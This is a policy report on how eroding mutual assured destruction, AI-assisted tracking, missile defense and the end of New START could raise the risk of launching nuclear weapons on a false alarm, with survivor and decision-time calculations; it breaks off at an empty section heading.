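# How weakening mutual assured destruction changes the risk of automated nuclear escalation

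## What mutual assured destruction requires, and how a warning becomes a launch order

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each of two nuclear-armed states can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, credits MAD with limiting great-power conflict since the late 1950s by making devastating retaliation nearly certain. Above all, MAD has to deter a counterforce strike, which is an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons or the means of commanding them, because a successful one would leave the victim unable to retaliate. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after such an attack, which requires nuclear forces and command links that can survive it.

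A state can own many weapons and still lack that ability. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) responded to a journalist's remark that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter, then an analyst at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving a massed attack at about one in a million, even in a very strong shelter. He argued that a retaliatory force had to clear every one of six hurdles: operate in peacetime without ruinous cost or accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses there, and destroy targets that might be sheltered.

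Mutual assured destruction requires enough weapons to survive a first strike. The leaders who command them and the communications that carry their orders must also survive, since a submarine won't retaliate if its captain never receives the order. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* treats protected decision centers and communications as part of the deterrent. The surviving warheads must then get through the attacker's defenses, which add to the losses from the first strike. A missile defense too thin to stop a full-scale attack might stop the smaller number of warheads left after a first strike, so even a modest defense can worry a state that already doubts its forces would survive.

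The last condition is that the opponent believes all this, since an attacker is deterred by the retaliation it expects. During a false alarm, however, the defender's estimate of its own forces matters. A government that privately doubts its submarines' ability to retaliate may react nervously to an alarm even if its opponent does not intend to attack.

### Which forces can wait

The United States has 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles and 450 silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic nuclear forces. The silos can't move and an opponent knows where each one is, so the missiles' survival depends on how well the silos are hardened, how accurate the attacker is and how many warheads the attacker is willing to use. Each Minuteman now carries a single warhead, and an attacker would have to use at least one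 to destroy it, which makes the exchange unattractive. But a crew can't make a silo harder to hit during an attack, so the only sure way to keep the missile from being destroyed there is to launch it. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that this "use-it-or-lose-it" problem may predispose a president to launch.

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry and fire missiles. Russia and China have them; the United States does not. The launchers survive when an attacker cannot track their movements. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that a disarming strike would require tracking all the launchers at once across a large country, passing their positions to the weapons, and hitting them before they moved. But a launcher parked in its garrison is about as easy to locate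 as a silo and much easier to destroy.

Submarines at sea are the hardest to find. The US Navy has 14 that carry 20 ballistic missiles each, and in September 2022 their missiles held 981 of the 1,420 US warheads counted under the New START arms treaty, or about 69 percent. The treaty, which expired in February 2026, counted each bomber as one warhead, so the submarines' share would be lower if the count included everything the bombers could carry. The submarines' weak point is communication. Wohlstetter rated the first missile submarines highly for survival but poorly for receiving orders, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the stations that sent them. The Navy still flies E-6B relay aircraft to guard against that.

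Bombers are vulnerable on the ground and have to face air defenses in flight, but unlike ballistic missiles, they can be sent up on an ambiguous warning and called back. Wohlstetter concluded that because nobody can reliably recall a missile, leaders must wait for much clearer evidence before firing one than before scrambling a bomber, and are less likely to fire at all.

A government has little need of fast warning if enough of its nuclear forces can survive an attack. With enough submarines at sea, a president who receives an alarm can wait to see whether anything explodes, and if nothing does, the alarm was false. A government that relies on silos, or on missile trucks still in their garrisons, must either accept the possible loss of those weapons or launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. US documents call this "launch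 under attack".

### From detection to launch

The United States has published more than most nuclear states about how a warning would travel from sensor to leader. Knight-Boyle reconstructs the process from official documents and interviews with former officials, including Robert Kehler, a general who once headed US Strategic Command.

A warning starts when infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust plume of a large rocket, almost as soon as the engine lights. Ground stations process the data and pass it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which would send out any launch order.

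Duty officers at NORAD and Strategic Command then report to their commanders and say how confident they initially are that an attack is under way. They weigh other intelligence as well as sensor data, and Knight-Boyle writes that a call to the president becomes more likely if the country is already in a crisis with the suspected attacker. This is reasonable because an attack is more likely in a crisis, but it also means that a false alarm is most likely to be believed when a mistake would be most dangerous.

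Five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, then pick up the missiles in mid-flight and estimate where they came from and where they will land. Together with the satellites, they allow two-sensor confirmation, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must detect an attack. Specialists call this dual phenomenology, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command and control describes it as drawing on two sources that use "different physical principles". The rule helps because sunlight glinting off a cloud, for example, might cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but should not cause one in a radar.

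However, the president may hear of the attack before the radars can provide any data, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under severe time pressure could order a launch without waiting for them. Officers use two-sensor confirmation to assess a warning, but the weapons can be launched without it.

As confidence in the assessment grows, officers bring in increasingly senior officials, until the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. Any of these advisers might be unreachable. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably call the president at once. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference, and analysts estimate that less than ten minutes would remain to decide.

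Only the president may order a launch. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president but is not in the chain of command for nuclear use. According to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Service judges that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. An incoming attack would leave very little time for that consultation.

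After that the process is mechanical by design. The president picks from a book of prepared strike options, or asks for something else if there is time, and proves his identity with a code card. The Pentagon command center turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. If an attack has knocked out the center, an airborne command post can take over. Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes. For silo missiles, five two-person crews share control of a squadron of 50, and any two crews can launch them by turning their keys, even if the other three refuse. The crews cannot know whether the warning behind the order was sound, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

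### A machine that reports, recommends or launches

People judge the evidence at two points in this chain, when duty officers assess the warning and when the president confers. Machines could take over that judgment to varying degrees, which public debate about "AI and the bomb" tends not to distinguish.

At the lowest level of automation, a machine detects a plume, matches it to a type of missile, and computes a track, and people decide what the track means. Such systems already exist, and Horowitz dates automation in nuclear infrastructure to the 1960s, long before machine learning. A false report can be dangerous even if the machine cannot launch anything. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, which had no power to launch, showed an American attack that was not happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, but a more trusting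 officer might have passed the warning on as real.

A machine that recommends goes further, advising the leader to treat the alarm as real or to choose one response over another. No public evidence shows that a nuclear state has such a system in its formal launch procedures. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, also finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command. But Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, thinks AI will almost certainly enter neighboring systems, such as intelligence analysis and conventional surveillance, and shape nuclear decisions from there, possibly without the decision-makers knowing.

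The finding about intentions is in slight tension with a statement Shanahan quotes in the same article. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. That could mean sorting sensor data faster or giving advice.

In practice, reporting an attack is hard to separate from recommending a response. Today a team of officers states how confident it is in a warning. Machine-learning systems often attach a confidence level to their output, as Horowitz notes. If software supplied that statement instead, a decision-maker with eight minutes left would find it very hard to treat a figure of 97 percent as information rather than a recommendation.

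At the highest degree of automation, a machine launches without any person deciding at the time. No government has acknowledged a system that does this. The nearest known case is the Soviet Perimeter system, but most accounts say it would pass launch authority to human officers after an attack, and experts dispute how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Automatically transmitting a president's order is different, because a person has already decided. US policy since 2022 has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The Congressional Research Service reports that a defense law for fiscal year 2025 added a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such an order. These commitments rule out launch by a machine alone, but they do much less to address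 the risk that a person in the loop will believe whatever the screen shows.

### The claim, and the case against it

When a leader cannot tell whether an alarm is real, launching could start a nuclear war over a false alarm, but waiting could mean losing whatever the incoming warheads can destroy. How bad that loss would be depends on second-strike capability. As that capability weakens, waiting becomes more dangerous, and a government may launch on weaker evidence. A government's launch threshold is the lowest probability of a real attack at which it would launch on warning. This report tests whether weakening MAD lowers that threshold, so that more sensor reports, true and false, end in a launch.

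Horowitz argues that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation, and that the reverse is also true. If that is right, a weak second-strike force raises the risk in two ways. It lowers the threshold for launch, and it tempts a frightened government to rely on faster machines and fewer people to pass warnings from sensors to the leader. AI may also help weaken these forces, for instance by making mobile launchers and submarines easier to track. These are predictions from theory, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is almost no empirical evidence about how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

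Many analysts think deterrence is sturdier than this. The Defense Post (2024) concludes that the balance Wohlstetter warned about was not delicate, because Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missiles soon gave the United States a force that could survive an attack. Horowitz also gives reasons for thinking the AI danger is overstated: submarines will probably stay hard to track, and militaries want systems that work and dislike giving up control of them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that states could restore the balance with the same technologies that upset it, but concedes that it is not yet clear how. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that AI can give a state only limited dominance as long as its rivals keep a secure second strike.

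Most of these objections deny that the forces are becoming vulnerable, or that AI will make them so. They leave open what would happen if the forces did become vulnerable, so much of the disagreement is about whether the weapons would survive. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held a stronger view. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) summarizes his argument that nuclear weapons are so destructive that leaders become cautious without any fine calculation, and the probability of major war between nuclear states approaches zero. That caution should also restrain a leader who receives an ambiguous alarm. But Waltz was explaining why nobody would choose to start a nuclear war, and a leader who believes that missiles are already in the air thinks another state has started one.

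The United States is a difficult case for the claim that a secure second strike reduces the pressure to launch early. Its submarines give it about as secure a second strike as any country has, yet it has kept the option of launching on warning since the Cold War. Defenders of this posture, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, answer that US forces are survivable and that nothing requires the president to use the option. Even if they are right, the security of the overall force has not removed the pressure created by its most exposed part, and survivability alone evidently does not determine a country's launch posture.

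To judge whether a new weapon, missile defense or AI tool makes a mistaken launch more likely, an analyst should first ask whether enough of the force would survive an attack to retaliate. If it would, most of the reason to launch quickly disappears. If it might not, the next questions are how many minutes the leader would have, what the sensors could establish about the incoming weapons in that time, and how much to trust the alarm. The answers determine what AI changes in the warning system and how people respond to its output. The analyst should consider launch postures and safeguards last, because they can change the outcome even when the weapons and sensors stay the same.

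## How to estimate whether a nuclear force would survive a first strike

Missile silos are the easiest forces to assess, because an attacker knows where they are. Suppose a country has N silos, an attacker aims k warheads at each one, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying its silo. A silo survives only if every warhead aimed at it fails, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^k. So:

Expected survivors = N(1 − p)^k

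If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead independently has a 60% chance of destroying its silo, 16 silos survive on average. The average falls to 4 if the chance is 80%, and to 1 if it is 90%. An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation also needs to know the probability that at least one silo survives, which can't be worked out from the average alone.

| Kill probability (p) | Average survivors, two warheads per silo | Chance that at least one survives | Average survivors, three warheads per silo | Chance that at least one survives |
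|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 | over 99.9% | 6.4 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 98% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 63% | 0.1 | 10% |

The value of p depends mostly on accuracy. A common approximation for a warhead that works is p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and C is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If R and C are equal, p is 0.5. If the attacker then halves C, p rises to 0.94. Because R grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, a weapon that is twice as accurate needs only an eighth of the yield to reach the same p. Reliability also limits p, since a missile that fails 10 percent of the time can't have a p above 0.9, however accurate it is.

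The formula assumes that warheads fail independently, but in a real attack many failures would share a cause. Debris from the first explosion might wreck the second warhead, or the silos might be harder than the attacker believed. Suppose the attacker thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6. The formula gives about 6 surviving missiles for the average value of 0.75. But it gives 1 survivor for 0.9 and 16 for 0.6, so the true expectation is 8.5, and the attacker has an even chance of facing about 16 missiles.

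A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, according to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, an October 2026 article on the defense-analysis website War on the Rocks. In the attacker's best two-warhead case above, where one silo missile survives, one undetected submarine would raise the surviving force to 17 missiles. Better accuracy against silos could remove only one missile from that total. For forces that move, the chance of finding them usually matters more than the chance of destroying them once found. An attacker who finds half of 100 mobile launchers and destroys all of those still leaves 50.

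### What the calculation gives for China

China is the most disputed case among the large nuclear powers. Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modeled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" throughout. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a notional force for 2035.

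In that model, an American strike today would destroy every Chinese silo. Even if China spent the next decade filling its new silo fields with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that already carried their warheads, only 2 to 3 of those missiles would survive. The estimate uses accuracy and silo-hardness values from earlier studies and covers only silos.

The basic formula shows how sensitive such a result is to p. CSIS expects China to build 350 new silo launchers by the 2030s. Two warheads aimed at each would leave 2 to 3 missiles if p were about 0.91 or 0.92, but 14 if p were 0.8 and about 32 if it were 0.7. The attack would use 700 warheads. CSIS assumes that the United States must hold half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. Half of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed is 775, so about 75 would be left for all other targets in China. CSIS concludes that a counterforce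 attack would use up too many warheads and that trying to exploit China's weakness would be dangerous.

The mobile launchers do better, if China disperses them in time. On high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. In peacetime, when most sit in fixed garrisons, very few would survive. One of China's six missile submarines is always on patrol, but CSIS rates them as a hundred times noisier than American or Russian ones and expects that in a crisis they would have to stay in protected waters near China. Even the new JL-3 missile can't reach most of the United States from there.

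China's arsenal has grown since Wu's last modeled year. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put it at about 600 warheads in July, with more in production. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2023), in *Speeding Toward Instability?*, argue that a larger and more varied force could make China resilient enough to no longer be highly vulnerable to counterforce. Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, relays a similar finding from two wargames that the Center for a New American Security ran in 2022, in which a larger, more diverse arsenal made China's second strike more survivable.

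However, a wargame records how its players judged a force rather than calculating how many missiles a strike would destroy. The CSIS figures already include a much bigger force in 2035, but they stay low because so much of the growth is in silos. Whether China's force becomes secure depends mainly on whether China builds quieter submarines and moves its launchers out of their garrisons more often. CSIS adds that the silos would help retaliation far more if China could launch their missiles before the silos were hit.

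### Accurate conventional missiles

Four developments could lower the estimated number of surviving weapons for any nuclear state. The first is conventional weapons, already in service, that are accurate enough to threaten nuclear forces. An attacker could use them to save its nuclear warheads and avoid being the first to use one. CSIS cites technical studies in which American cruise missiles, even under GPS jamming, destroyed silos about as effectively as nuclear warheads.

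In recent wars, such attacks appear to have disabled large parts of an enemy's force, but not all of it. In June 2025 Israel used smuggled drones, infiltrators and precision strikes against Iran's mobile missile launchers, and claims to have destroyed 120 of them, a third of the prewar force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, but its salvos later shrank to a few dozen. Ukraine hid small drones in cargo trucks and used them to hit Russian bombers on their airfields. Experts estimate that it damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers.

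These results were remarkable for a conventional war, but two-thirds of Iran's launchers survived. If those launchers had carried nuclear missiles, the attack would have been a catastrophe for Israel. Tomahawks and similar missiles lack the range to reach China's inland silo fields, and CSIS expects that a war might already have used up much of the stock. Conventional missiles therefore look more useful for adding to a nuclear strike than for replacing one.

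### Tracking launchers and submarines

AI could help an attacker most by finding moving targets. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed this in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and that machine learning, trained partly on pictures of launchers in Beijing's parades, could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bombard.

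At sea, software could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar to detect submarines. In the most ambitious version, which Pimpale describes, radar and lidar would provide occasional sightings, and underwater drones would have to follow each submarine between them. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud, can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine in some conditions. Lidar, which uses pulses of light, can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, but only in clear weather.

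As of late 2026, no country has such a system at close to the necessary scale. The first satellite in the American radar constellation that Pimpale discusses is due to launch in 2028, and underwater drones still can't reliably operate on their own for long.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the missile defense program that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In September 2026 Michael Guetlein, the Space Force general in charge, described a smaller first goal of defending against a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation" by 2028. The second stage, due by 2035, depends on technology that isn't ready. Guetlein estimates that the program will cost $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully carried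 out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

The most contested part of Golden Dome is a constellation of interceptors in orbit. Flight tests start in 2027. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* relays Bloomberg reporting that by December 2026 the Pentagon had dropped several firms, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition to build the constellation, and that Guetlein had said the interceptors would not go ahead unless the cost was acceptable.

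According to War on the Rocks, there is no prospect of a defense that could stop a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. But in CSIS's 2030s scenario, China is left with fewer than 30 warheads, and supporters of missile defense hope to stop an attack of that size.

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. As a rough estimate, they would stop about 20 of 30 incoming warheads if every interceptor went to a real warhead and their successes were independent. If each warhead traveled with five decoys that the defense couldn't distinguish from it, only about 7 interceptors would go to real warheads. They would stop about 4, and 26 warheads would get through. War on the Rocks reports that the ground-based system has yet to show it can tell warheads from decoys,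 so the second estimate is more realistic if the attacker has built decent decoys.

### The end of New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). It expired on February 5, 2026.

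The warhead limit held down k in the survivor formula. If p is 0.8, an attack on the 400 deployed American Minuteman missiles with two warheads per silo would leave 16 missiles, and one with three per silo would leave about 3. But the third warhead raises the total needed from 800 to 1,200, which under the treaty would have left Russia about 350 for submarine bases, airfields, command posts and everything else. Without the limit, Russia can put more warheads on its missiles and have enough for all of these targets at once, and the United States can do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judged in February that both governments seemed poised to deploy more warheads.

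The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, long before the treaty ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, stopped following the treaty's verification rules. Each country now relies on its own intelligence to count the other's warheads. Satellites can count silos, but they can't easily show how many warheads sit on each missile, so a cautious planner will assume a high number.

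Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump declined and asked for a new treaty that would include China. In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration in Shenzhen promising dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

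### Could a lead in AI make a disarming strike possible?

Pimpale thinks AI could combine all these threats. To disarm a rival, an attacker must prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any remaining missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that this is physically possible but has been too expensive. If AI did most of the engineering, a country with a large lead could build satellites, accurate missiles and interceptors faster and more cheaply than its rival could build countermeasures. Pimpale sets the scenario in the mid-2030s and estimates that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient advantage.

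The argument depends on how far costs would fall. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. AI then cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, making defense cheaper than attack. That is a hundredfold reduction, but the article forecasts only a tenfold reduction for the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. Decoys would then make defense more expensive than attack again.

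Even a tenfold fall in costs also looks hard to achieve based on the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two launch companies Pimpale uses as examples. The direct costs of building and launching make up 31 to 51 percent of their spending. If AI made research, engineering and administration free but left these direct costs unchanged, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale responds that the direct costs also include a lot of office work and overpriced components. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

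Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, and submarines are their strongest evidence. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound bends and scatters in it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. An attacker must also find all of them at the same moment. If eight submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of tracking and sinking each one, it sinks all eight only 66 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of sinking all eight, it needs a 99.4 percent chance against each.

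If one AI system tracked every submarine, the chances of finding each one would be much less independent. The system might find all eight, or miss them all if the defender had discovered a way to fool it. The attacker couldn't know in advance which would happen, because nobody can rehearse sinking another country's whole submarine fleet. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe it if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Winter-Levy says each submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so a small doubt should be enough to stop the attack.

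On land, decoys increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. If a country with 100 mobile launchers built 300 dummies, an attacker who could not tell them apart would need 800 warheads to aim two at each. Netting over roads, short moves at night and faster trucks also help protect the launchers. None of these measures requires advanced AI, so a country that is behind in AI can still use them. Better software might distinguish the dummies from real launchers, but it needs reliable training data, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify that data. At sea, a defender can create a decoy by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker.

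Pimpale accepts that defenders can build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly, but expects an attacker with better AI to adapt faster. Pimpale also argues that the attacker would not have to hunt for every launcher and submarine. In a surprise attack in peacetime, the mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and most submarines would be in port, with only a handful at sea. The attacker would not need to find all of those if a missile defense could stop their missiles. Pimpale describes a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for this purpose.

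The two sides disagree most about missile defense. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that a single missed submarine would ruin an attack if the attacker has no missile defense. An attacker would no longer need near-perfect tracking if its defense could reliably stop 100 or 200 warheads among their decoys. The United States is far from having such a defense in late 2026, and the first stage of Golden Dome is not designed to provide one.

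The argument for secure deterrence also fits the United States and Russia well, but it is weaker for China, which has one noisy submarine on patrol and most of its launchers in known garrisons. That makes China much closer to the peacetime target Pimpale describes. But China could respond by keeping more submarines and launchers on the move, which costs far less than building a new arsenal. Both sides of the debate also make assumptions about how much time the defender will have. Countermeasures work if the defender has years to build them, as it has had throughout the nuclear age, but Lalwani concedes that a very rapid AI takeoff could change the conclusion.

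Besides finding the weapons, an attacker could try to prevent retaliation by blocking the order to fire. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker do this, and the hardest to assess. An attacker can't safely test malware on a rival's nuclear command network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a war. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

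### Weapons that strengthen retaliation

A new weapon can also make a second strike more secure. A rocket releases a hypersonic glide vehicle, which then glides and maneuvers through the upper atmosphere. *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Fetter, Thies and Mizin, 2024) largely concludes that these weapons make a nuclear force more survivable, although many officials have described them as a first-strike threat.

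American midcourse interceptors use infrared sensors to find and hit a reentry vehicle, the body that carries a ballistic missile's warhead, while it coasts through space. Below about 100 kilometers, the air heats the interceptor so much that its sensor can't detect the target. Glide vehicles fly at 40 to 50 kilometers, so these interceptors can't engage them. Lower-altitude defenses, such as the Patriot system, can protect an airfield but not a country. A state that doubts whether its surviving missiles could get through should therefore feel more confident if some of them carry glide vehicles. Fetter and colleagues also find that gliders are no more accurate than maneuvering warheads states could already build, and that they arrive only slightly sooner than ordinary reentry vehicles, so they add little to a disarming attack.

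Russia has fielded the Avangard glide vehicle since 2019 and plans to put it on a new heavy missile, the Sarmat. An International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis of satellite images suggests that the Sarmat may have entered service after years of failed tests, Proto Thema's *Ο αρχικατάσκοπος του Πούτιν στέλνει πυρηνικές απειλές στη Δύση* reported in December 2026. Any advantage the glider gives Russia may not last, because the Pentagon also wants Golden Dome to include interceptors that can hit gliders inside the atmosphere.

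Russia's two nuclear-powered weapons are both meant to get past missile defenses. The Burevestnik cruise missile, which NATO calls Skyfall, has a reactor that in principle lets it fly around defenses over almost any distance. The Poseidon torpedo avoids them by traveling underwater. Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* traces both weapons to Russian fear of American missile shields in the early 2000s, and reports the analyst William Alberque's view that Poseidon is mainly for retaliation.

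ifeng's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), which relays the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gives the Poseidon torpedo a top speed of 110 to 130 kilometers an hour. Even at that speed, it would take more than three days to travel 10,000 kilometers. That is too slow to destroy silos before their missiles launch, but Poseidon could devastate a coastal city after a war had begun.

Poseidon is still in testing, and the experts Izvestia consulted expect the first ones to go on duty before 2030. The Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry it, began sea trials in August 2026. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) says there is no confirmation that Poseidon exists as a finished weapon, and that modeling contradicts the Russian boast that the weapon could cause a catastrophic radioactive tsunami.

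### Real and feared vulnerability

Fear of vulnerability can change what a state does even when its forces are safe. Russia designed Poseidon to counter defenses that the United States might build one day, although it did not need the weapon to overwhelm the existing 44 interceptors. If the tests succeed, Russia will have a working weapon.

A state can also remain calm while its force is vulnerable. China's small force was exposed for decades, yet China did not put it on a hair trigger. Wu (2013) explains in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China relied on "first strike uncertainty", leaving an opponent unsure that a disarming attack would completely succeed. A few surviving weapons may be enough by this standard, because no American president could count on there being none. A planner who wants assured retaliation would find the CSIS numbers alarming, but one who only wants to keep the attacker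 in doubt would find them tolerable.

China now seems less satisfied with that standard. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate might push it to build a larger force or adopt launch on warning. China has since enlarged its force and moved toward launch on warning. American policy has probably added to China's worry. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe how Chinese experts grew suspicious when the United States would not say whether it accepted that the two countries were vulnerable to each other. CSIS notes that China already treats Golden Dome as proof that Washington wants "absolute security" for itself.

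Pimpale expects AI to have this effect before anyone builds the systems that would make a disarming strike work. A government that believes its deterrent will fail in ten years has reason now to expand its arsenal, decide faster and rely more on warnings of an attack. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that a disarming strike will never be feasible, that government will have accepted a higher risk of launching on a false alarm without needing to.

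A government's own estimates of how much of its force would survive will probably be pessimistic. An analyst judging a new weapon or defense should therefore run the calculation twice, once with the most likely values and once with the values a worried planner in the threatened country would choose. If two warheads were aimed at each of 350 Chinese silos, an outsider who doubts American accuracy might set p at 0.8 and estimate that 14 silos would survive. A Chinese planner would more likely set p at 0.92, estimate that two would survive, and look for a way to launch before the warheads arrive.

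## How to calculate the minutes left for a decision

A government that fears losing its silos needs to know how long its leader could wait before ordering a launch. Decision time is the number of minutes between confirmation of an attack and the last moment at which crews could still carry out a launch order:

Decision time = flight time − time to confirmation − time needed to carry out the order

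Flight time runs from launch to the first impact on the weapons the leader wants to save. Time to confirmation runs from launch until sensor data meets the government's standard of proof. The American standard is two-sensor confirmation, so this period ends when a radar detects what the satellites have already reported. The last term is the time from the president's order until the missiles leave their silos.

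### A Russian missile fired at North Dakota

Fetter and colleagues calculate these times for a missile fired from Dombarovsky, a Russian base near Kazakhstan, at the silos around Minot, North Dakota. They compare a reentry vehicle on the most energy-efficient path with a glide vehicle. All times except in the last row are minutes after launch.

| Event | Reentry vehicle | Glide vehicle |
|---|---|---|
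| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar in Greenland detects the weapon | 9 | 18 |
| Last order that would save all the silo missiles | 23 | 20 |
| Impact at Minot | 32 | 29 |
| Decision time | 14 | 2 |

Fetter and colleagues assume that the president must give the order at least nine minutes before impact. That leaves 32 − 9 − 9 = 14 minutes to decide for the reentry vehicle and 29 − 18 − 9 = 2 minutes for the glide vehicle.

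The glide vehicle cuts decision time by 12 minutes. Nine of those minutes are lost because the radar detects it later, and three because it arrives sooner. The defender could therefore recover most of the lost time with a better sensor.

The radar detects the glide vehicle late because the curve of the Earth hides low objects. By simple geometry, a radar can detect an object 1,000 kilometers up from about 3,400 kilometers away, but one 50 kilometers up from only about 800 kilometers away. A reentry vehicle on this route climbs above 1,000 kilometers, while a glide vehicle spends most of its flight below 50. The Minot example is the best case for the defender because the path runs almost directly over the Greenland radar. On other routes, a radar would detect the glide vehicle even later, and the president might have no time left after confirmation.

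The two-minute figure counts only the time with radar evidence, but the president's conference can start before the radar detects anything. In the glide vehicle case, the president would have up to 17 minutes with only the satellite evidence, then two minutes with the radar evidence as well.

On the other hand, the table counts from the radar's first detection, before officers have judged the data and reported it to the president. If those steps took four minutes, the president would have 10 minutes for the reentry vehicle instead of 14, and the confirmation of the glide vehicle would arrive too late to use.

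Fetter and colleagues point out that Russia would need hundreds of glide vehicles to threaten most of the 400 American silos. If Russia instead added a few to a large attack with ordinary warheads, the radar would detect the ordinary warheads nine minutes after launch. The glide vehicles would still land first, so the president would have to give the order by the 20-minute mark, but would have 11 minutes after confirmation instead of two.

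### Are hypersonic weapons unusually fast?

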